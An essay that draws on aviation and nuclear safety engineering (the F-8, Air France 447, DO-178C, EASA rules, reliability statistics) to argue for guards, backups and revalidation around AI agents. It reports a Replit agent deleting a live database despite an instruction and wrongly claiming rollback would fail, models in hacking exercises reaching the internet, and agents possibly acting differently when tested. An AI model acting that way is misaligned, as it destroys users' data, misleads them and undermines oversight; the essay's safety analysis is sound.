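If the vehicle could get within 50 meters of the wall before the next check, the guard has to brake now. At twice the speed, that threshold rises to 180 meters. The calculation requires only the vehicle's speed and its distance to the wall, so engineers can verify the guard even if they cannot explain the experimental software's steering. Similarly, if an agent can commit $500 between checks, a guard on its spending has to stop it $500 below the limit.

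Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose new control laws were meant to keep the aircraft within the range where a simpler set, based on the 747's, could take over.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement with learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Built-in limits and the safety pilots on board could each disconnect the AI and return the airplane to its ordinary controls. DARPA, the defense research agency that ran the program, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Few engineers would revise an airplane's only control system that quickly, but the fallback made it reasonable to try. DARPA also reported that the pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, so those flights provide little evidence about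 how well it works.

#### The case for guards around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI in general. They argue that engineers need to know how a critical component works and how it fails before relying on it, and that engineers don't know this about AI. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with successively simpler systems. Nuclear plants are a model for this approach, with simpler protection systems that back up the normal controls and can shut the reactor down.

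A simple guard also avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found with voting. Engineers cannot just multiply the failure rates of two programs, but Bev Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that a different multiplication is sound:

chance of a failure getting through ≤ chance the complex system fails × chance the guard has any flaw

A guard with no flaws catches every failure, whichever cases the complex system gets wrong. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden action once in 100 tries, and there is a 1% chance that the guard contains a flaw. The chance of a forbidden action getting through on a given try is then at most 1 in 10,000.

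This works only for a guard simple enough that it might be flawless, which a language model is not. With a model as the guard, the second number is practically 1, so the formula gives no improvement. Such a guard may still be very useful, as Anthropic's classifier seems to be, but showing this requires measuring how many of the agent's errors it catches. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish guards that have strong assurance from guards that don't.

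But many guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other cars are, and conventional software is poor at working that out from camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also acknowledge that for an agent that does general office work, it is hard to specify a correct result, let alone check for one. They still want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly for high-risk uses. If the checker is itself an AI, they want it to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable.

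That last condition is hard to meet because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It is easier to meet if the guard has a narrower job than the agent. Conventional code cannot tell whether a supplier's invoice is fair, but it can refuse to pay any account not on the company's list. That check limits the damage from the agent's bad decisions, and writing it doesn't require a definition of a good decision.

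Bloomfield and Rushby call it intractable to align opaque AI models, meaning to make them behave as people intend, and want engineers to concentrate on using AI safely instead. The incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises support the emphasis on safe use, because proper isolation would have kept the models off the internet however they behaved. But once the isolation had failed, the outcome depended on the models' behavior, and only some of them stopped. Guards reduce how much depends on the model's behavior, but they also fail, so it seems unwise to give up on either guards or alignment.

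### People as the fallback

When no machine can take over, designers usually rely on a person. On Air France flight 447, this failed even though the earlier steps worked. The account below comes from the 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA.

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a reduced control law. This law lacked the usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

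Detection and switching had worked. The aircraft was flying level, and the pilots could have kept it in a safe state by holding roughly the same pitch and engine power. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

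The design of the stall warning made things worse. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The pilots had also never been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and had to attempt it for the first time in an emergency. Other A330 and A340 crews had kept control after losing their airspeed readings in similar conditions, so the task was possible.

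The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The better the automation, the less practice people get. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, draws on her paper to warn about AI assistants. It cites a study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

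The article's example of a bad takeover is China Airlines flight 006 in 1985. A Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, and the autopilot kept the wings nearly level against the uneven thrust. This hid from the captain how much correction the aircraft needed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered. The F-8's backup started from the digital system's latest commands, whereas the captain had to work out the commands himself while the aircraft was already turning over.

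#### Approving an agent's actions

A person who approves each action in advance has an easier job in one respect, because nothing has happened yet and they don't need to hurry. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users may be a sign that people hurry anyway.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic's trial is better evidence, because most testers missed the dangerous command. They probably missed it partly because such commands are rare. At one dangerous request in 1,000, an engineer who reviews 50 requests a day will see a dangerous one about once a month, after approving 999 harmless ones.

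Airlines inject faults in simulators so that pilots practice diagnosing problems and flying by hand before they need to. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A company could slip harmless imitations of dangerous requests into an agent's approval queue to measure how many its reviewers catch, which would also give the reviewers a reason to keep looking. The company could also have its staff occasionally do the agent's work by hand, much as the F-8's pilots engaged the backup on every flight.

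Sending people fewer requests would help too. If an automatic guard checks routine actions and a person reviews only large or unusual ones, each request gets more attention. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* suggests considering the reverse, with the AI monitoring the person as a spelling checker does. This keeps people in practice, but they then do most of the work an agent is supposed to save them.

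Some regulators may ask more of operators than this. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. Krier's job was easier because any abnormality was reason enough to press the paddle. An operator who must decide whether an unusual recommendation is a fault or a good idea will need more time, so the inequality at the start of this section may no longer hold.

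### Actions with no safe state or no undo

Stopping an agent is often safe, as most discussions of agents assume, but it can leave work half done. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old one as it goes. If someone stops it halfway, neither database is complete. Within a single database, engineers can avoid this with a transaction, which makes either all of a set of changes or none of them, but an agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another has no such protection.

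Other actions finish almost as soon as they begin. The time until serious harm in the inequality is then close to zero, so no fallback can be fast enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that strategies based on recovery do not directly apply to irreversible risks. Designers have to block such actions beforehand or change them so that somebody can still reverse them.

| Action | What people may be able to undo | What they can't | A way to make time |
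|---|---|---|---|
| Sending money | A bank or an honest recipient may return it | Recovering money that a thief has moved on | Hold large payments for a day |
| Publishing data | The owner can take it down | Recalling copies that others have made | Publish to an internal page first |
| Deleting records | Staff can restore a backup | Recovering changes made since that backup | Hide the records for 30 days before erasing them |

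Taking something down quickly may not be enough. By the time PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package, outside systems had already installed it.

#### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but it worked when Lemkin tried it.

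The data could be recovered because Replit's system had kept earlier versions, which the agent had not destroyed, and because Lemkin checked the agent's claim instead of accepting it. His instruction to make no changes had not protected the data, because the agent still had permission to delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is a better safeguard than an instruction, since an agent that can reach only a test copy cannot delete the original.

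Having backups is not always enough. In January 2017, a human engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data on the wrong server while trying to fix a database problem. None of the company's several regular backup methods could restore the data properly. One had been failing for some time, but the warning emails had not reached the staff. GitLab recovered most of its data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy for another purpose about six hours earlier. It lost the database changes from those six hours.

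The F-8 team would have found such a fault before takeoff. A company can run the equivalent test by regularly restoring a backup to a spare machine and checking that the data are complete. It should do this before giving an agent permission to delete anything, and store the backups under an account the agent cannot use. If the same login can erase both the data and the backups, one bad command can destroy both.

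## How much evidence is enough

A successful test restore shows that a backup worked once. Whether that is enough depends on how often people will rely on the backup and how much they would lose if it failed. Aviation regulators have put numbers on this kind of judgment.

### The severity scale

Under US and European rules for large airliners, failures with worse outcomes must be rarer. The table also gives the matching level in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

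| Severity | Typical outcome | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

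A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of an aircraft type. The figure of one in a billion comes from rough arithmetic in the regulators' guidance. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that tenth:

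1 in 1 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion

The 100 was a round guess, so the limit is less exact than it looks. The dive on Qantas flight 72 probably counts as hazardous on this scale, and one such event in more than 28 million flight hours is within the limit.

NASA had a similar figure in mind for the F-8. Tomayko reports that the agency eventually wanted to demonstrate 99.9999999% reliability, and he gives several other figures from the period:

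| System | Reliability | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo computer, demonstrated | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| SR-71 triple-channel stability system, achieved | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Commercial aviation, from FAA records | 99.999565% | 1 in 230,000 |
| Air Force analog fly-by-wire, goal | 99.999977% | 1 in 4.3 million |
| F-8, eventual goal | 99.9999999% | 1 in 1 billion |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Apollo's target was the probability that the computer would be working at any given instant, while the Air Force's goal covered a two-hour mission. But the F-8's goal allowed a million times fewer failures than the Apollo computer's record, and a difference in units can't explain much of a gap that size.

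### The rule of three

A short calculation shows what a record without failures can support. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

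p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper limit is about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If there has been one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

The rule applies to hours as well as trials. The F-8's digital system ran for about 44 hours in Phase I without failing, which supports a rate no higher than one failure in 15 hours. Apollo's computers ran for 1,400 hours in flight without failing, which supports a rate no higher than one in about 470 hours. To support a rate of one in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many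 hours.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that fails once in n trials on average has a 37% chance of completing n trials without a failure, so it could have the same record as a perfect system. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that nobody changes the system during the trials, and that somebody notices every failure.

Utah's prescription trials show why a few hundred cases are limited evidence of safety. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 in a drug group, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At 1,000 renewals a month, that rate would mean 12 dangerous ones. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewals, the upper limit falls to 0.24%, or between two and three a month. That may be acceptable for a drug where a doctor can easily correct the error, but probably not for a blood thinner.

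### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to measure such a rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in about ten billion hours. They calculate how long testers would wait, on average, to see the first failure:

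| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. A single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by testing a program, fixing each bug they found, plotting how the failure rate fell and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five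 programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest that enough testing could be practical in one case, when a system acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly. If a system responds only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls act much more often, but many AI agents do act this rarely. An agent might decide on one large payment a day, for example. If a simulated case took a minute, 1,000 copies running in parallel would get through the roughly 400 million cases needed in less than a year.

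The difficulty would be writing 400 million realistic cases and knowing the right answer to each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion about testing as Butler and Finelli. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had therefore become whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers. With an AI agent, another doubt is whether it behaves the same way once it has recognized a test.

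Littlewood and Strigini say that how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, and that some safety systems are only a few lines of code. People often cite them as putting the limit at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but they did not set a fixed limit. They also see an honest alternative to stretching the evidence, which is to set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and let society decide openly whether to accept the risk.

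### Confidence from past operation

One way to make the requirement less demanding is to cover a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to airliners, noting that aircraft of the A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. Those tests could not have supported a prediction about 62 million flights. But at the start, the regulator needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will be flying in the first six months. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six, when more aircraft will be flying.

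In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how far each step can go. They start with the assessor's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident of the relevant kind. For the case where it does have a fault, they make the most pessimistic assumption about how often the fault shows itself. A common fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one is unlikely to matter soon, so the worst case is a fault with a frequency between the two.

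Suppose the assessor is 82% confident that there is no dangerous fault. The system has run for a year without an accident, and the assessor wants to know about the next year. In roughly the worst case, a faulty system has an even chance of getting through each year:

chance of one safe year = 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91

chance of two safe years = 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.865

chance that a safe second year follows a safe first = 0.865 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 95%

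The same method gives the starting confidence that other extensions would need. Each row of the table leads to a 95% chance of no accident:

| Further operation, compared with the safe record so far | Starting confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4% as much | 7% |
| 20% as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

When an assessor starts with little confidence, a safe record supports only a small extension. In the last row, the record adds almost nothing, and the assessor relies on what they believed at the start.

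The method limits the amount of operation, not calendar time, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. Suppose a fleet has flown safely for five years, and its record supports five times as much further operation. If the fleet's size is constant, it can fly for another 25 years. If it has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach the limit in about 7.2 years, or 5.8 if production suddenly doubles. AI agents can spread much faster than aircraft. Suppose a company's agent has handled 1,000 tasks a day for 90 days without a serious error, and this record supports another 90,000 tasks. If the company raises the volume to 10,000 tasks a day, the agent will reach the limit in nine days.

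The weak point is the starting confidence. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a driverless car on public roads is free of dangerous faults. For a short trial, they would accept reasonable confidence that its accident rate is very low. Confidence is at least as hard to justify for a general-purpose AI agent, so its owner would have to begin with small extensions of its control.

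The record also has to identify the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give a hypothetical example of a monitor that can interrupt a driverless car's plans. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would not distinguish needless braking from a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad find that assessors using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

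They also point out that after an intervention, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Engineers have to reconstruct that from the data recorded beforehand. A company whose guard blocks an agent's action has the same problem when it judges whether the block was right.

### What DO-178C asks for instead

Initial confidence in an airliner's software comes mostly from how engineers built and checked it. Apollo's engineers relied on this kind of evidence. Philip Felleman, who managed Draper's work on the F-8, told Tomayko that they could trace every piece of metal in the Apollo computer back to its mine.

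DO-178C, issued in 2011 to replace a version from 1992, applies a similar discipline to software. It has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. One of the most important is tracing, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes as running in both directions. Engineers must be able to trace each system requirement through more detailed software requirements to the code and tests, and trace any piece of code back to the requirement that explains it. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works correctly.

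The F-8's dead band is a convenient example, although the F-8 predates the standard. A requirement might say that moving the stick less than an inch must not move the stabilizer. Some lines of code would subtract that inch, and a test would move the stick half an inch and check that the stabilizer stayed still. If a reviewer found another line that changed the dead band at high speed, and no requirement mentioned speed, the engineers would have to justify the line or remove it.

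At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, the tests must show that changing only the height stops the warning, and that changing only the gear does too. For many objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

None of this measures a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the older version of the standard as requiring a very low failure probability, then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that a system met the requirement. They admit that some people called this a caricature. Others used their argument to defend the regulators, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators are right not to ask for it.

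The safety record of airliners is a strong argument for the current approach as a whole, but weaker evidence of which parts make it work. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry still did not collect evidence on this, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of both good development practice and independent checks that include statistical testing. But as Bishop and colleagues note, the individual systems it assesses usually don't have to meet a target as strict as one in a billion.

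#### The chance that the argument is wrong

Careful safety arguments sometimes turn out to be wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this possibility matters for a new system:

chance of an accident ≤ chance the claim is right × claimed rate + chance the claim is wrong × rate if it is wrong

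In their example, the claimed rate is one accident in a billion uses. The assessors are 99% sure of it, and if they are wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

The second part of the sum accounts for almost all the risk. Even if engineers improved the claim to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real airliners, but the reasoning seems sound.

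The risk falls if engineers can also show that a second, more modest claim would hold even if their first were wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 10% of new aircraft models turn out much worse than claimed and have an accident once in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the engineers could show that even a bad model would have an accident no more than once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For an AI agent, a spending limit that holds whatever the agent decides can support this second kind of claim.

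### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C assumes that people wrote the code to meet requirements. In a neural network, the code is a short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers could easily trace it to requirements. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers set by training, and engineers can't trace the value of a particular weight to a requirement. The tests of individual decisions also show much less, because nearly every input runs through the same lines of code.

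Zietsman quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman also emphasizes that a language model may give different answers to the same question. That seems the lesser problem, since engineers can often make the random choices repeatable. Even if the model always gave the same answer to the same question, its individual weights could not be traced to requirements.

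The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a replacement. EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to analyze or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

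An agent that drafts a code change would be at about Level 1. One that merges changes while an engineer watches would be at about Level 2, and one that works overnight with nobody watching would be at Level 3.

For the lower levels, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data and training instead of evidence about each line of code. Engineers would show, for example, that the training data cover the conditions the system will meet and that the system performs well enough on data it has not seen. EASA also wants people to be able to understand why the system produced a given output.

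In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The consultation closed in February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal during 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation, but EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet list it at the end of May. EASA (2026) took comments until August 12 on draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

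Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on a standard that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. Zietsman gives December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* schedules the supporting information for June 2027.

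As Zietsman describes it, engineers using the new standard check whether they have fully described the conditions in which the system will operate, whereas under the old standard, DO-178C, they check whether the requirements are complete. They trace which data produced which model. They also set statistical limits on performance, whereas under DO-178C they expect the same input to give the same output.

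If the main evidence for a learned system is its performance on test data, the rule of three applies, and 30,000 test images without an error support a claim of an error rate no lower than 1 in 10,000. This may be why EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*. A learned system could still be used in higher-risk areas if a simpler system guards it.

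The first requirement, describing the operating conditions, would be especially hard to meet for a general-purpose agent. Engineers can list the kinds of weather, light and runway that a runway-recognition camera system will encounter, but an office agent may have to deal with anything somebody emails to it.

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the instructions people give an agent, since these are fixed documents that a reviewer can check. Zietsman says they should state what counts as success, how somebody will verify it, and when the instructions expire. A related study by Zietsman found that 37% of such documents fell below its quality threshold, but that threshold is not neutral, because Zietsman is promoting a framework for writing them. Clear instructions are still worth having, but they are not evidence that the agent will follow them, since Replit's agent made changes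 despite a clear instruction to change nothing.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced the largest public record of AI acting on its own in a dangerous setting. They also have an easier safety target than airliners. American drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles, or one per four million hours at 25 miles an hour.

Even this takes a long time to test. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Prior evidence can shorten the test, but not by much. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the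 target.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven about 127 million miles with no one at the wheel by September 2025. By the company's own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That figure depends on a fair estimate of how often people crash on those streets, but small errors in the estimate could not explain such a large difference.

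The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record could have been luck. Cars with far fewer serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people, but that inference could be wrong if the cars have some rare fault that leads straight to a fatal crash.

### How reliable agents are

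AI agents are improving very quickly on average. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

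Such a score shows what an agent can do but gives little idea of the harm it might cause. Most of the failures are presumably work that a client would send back, which counts as minor on aviation's scale. Suppose one agent fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks, each time by producing a clumsy draft. Another fails on only ten, but in one of those it deletes a customer database. Most companies would prefer the first agent, even though it fails five times as often.

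Rare errors are also easy to miss. If neither agent had deleted anything in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a month could lose up to 30 databases in that time. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the company would need three million tests, each realistic enough to give the agent a chance to delete something important.

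An average can also hide inconsistency. An agent with a 90% success rate might always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth, in which case its owner could learn to assign the tenth kind to people. Another agent with the same average might fail at random on one in ten attempts at any kind of task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and its owner could never be sure which attempt would fail.

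The benchmark τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how consistently agents succeed by repeating each task. Agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as returning a purchase, and the benchmark checks the shop's database at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. GPT-4o is now old, but the measure is still useful.

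*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from safety engineering. It scores 14 models on whether they give consistent results, cope with small changes to a task, fail predictably and avoid severe errors. It found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more. Models released since may be more reliable, but a company can't assume so from their higher average accuracy.

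For the most severe errors, a company will usually do better to add a guard than to keep testing the agent. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 realistic tasks without attempting a forbidden deletion, which supports a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000. A simple blocking rule that is 99% likely to be flawless lowers that limit to about 1 in 100,000, by Littlewood and Rushby's formula. The company would need 300,000 tasks without an attempt to support that figure by testing the agent alone.

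## When a change makes old evidence invalid

Those 3,000 tasks are evidence only about the agent that completed them. If its developer replaces the model, or the company widens its permissions, someone has to ask whether the old record still applies. Revalidation means establishing whether it does after a change in the system, its authority or its surroundings. For example, an agent that handles refunds might get a new model, a higher spending limit or customers in another country. The higher limit and the new customers are easy to overlook because they don't change the software.

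### Software changes on the F-8

The F-8 team changed its software often. The Phase I specification went through more than a dozen revisions, and Tomayko describes four kinds of change that required different approvals. Draper's software manager could approve a simple code change alone. Correcting an error, or building something differently from the plan, also needed approval from NASA's software manager. A change to the specification needed the project manager's approval as well.

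The engineers had separate rules for the tape they loaded before each flight. A program called SHERLOCK looked for invalid formats, unreasonable values and loading errors. After any change, the engineers had to run SHERLOCK again before making a flight tape, then try the tape in the Iron Bird. They sent a summary of the changes to the pilots and key engineers. Before the flight, they compared a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the computer's memory, to confirm that the airplane had received the tape they had tested.

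These rules did not prevent every mistake. The team had to abort its only flight of February 1973 because someone had left out an item when loading the tape, and the software got stuck repeating a few instructions.

A subtler fault appeared on April 6. For that day's first flight, the engineers had simplified one of the roll modes by disabling an integrator, a part of the program that adds up a signal over time, but had left in the logic that kept its output within limits. After McMurtry landed and switched off the telemetry, the ailerons, the wing panels that roll an airplane, moved to a position that would have rolled it in flight. The limiting logic had produced a correction for the disabled integrator, and that correction remained as a constant command even when the stick was centered.

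Szalai's team took two days to reproduce the fault, and managed it only once in several tries. They spent another week analyzing the data, then fixed the fault by setting one constant to zero. SHERLOCK probably could not have found the fault, because each value on the tape was reasonable by itself. Another part of the program depended on the function that the engineers had removed, so removing a function is not necessarily safer than adding one.

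Krier flew the airplane again three hours after the fault appeared, before anyone knew the cause. This was the flight that ended on the analog backup. Tomayko attributes that switch to low hydraulic pressure, not to the ailerons, but before takeoff nobody could have ruled out a repeat of the aileron fault.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the drop probably happened while control was passing from one of the aircraft's two ELAC computers to the other. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US accident investigators'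 report as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

Airbus suspected L104, a recent version of the ELAC's software. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article by space-weather scientists in Belgium, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. It ruled out all but a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely, because there was no burst of solar protons on the day of the incident.

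A software update could make an aircraft more vulnerable to particle strikes, even though a strike is a hardware event. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how. Software can keep three copies of an important value, so that if a particle corrupts one, the program can restore it from the others. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, used this method in the A380's landing-gear software. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect the function's data well enough. This is an informed guess, since the investigation was still open. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Ladkin, 2025) raised the possibility that the hardware also differed, because the order to airlines referred to replacing or modifying the computer.

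If Daniels is right, the long record of the earlier software was no evidence about the new function. Ordinary test flights would also have had little chance of exposing the fault, because a particle has to hit the wrong bit at the wrong moment. To find it, the engineers would have had to introduce bit flips deliberately, much as the F-8 team introduced sensor failures. Aircraft with L104 were still flying on November 11, when a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level.

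On the day of Airbus's announcement, EASA ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 fleet. EASA issued it because, in the worst case, the elevators could move enough to overstress the aircraft's structure, according to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the order. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

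Most of the fleet went back to the earlier software quickly. ch-aviation reported that the change took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labor, or $255, for each of about 550 American aircraft. Airbus said that by December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the work.

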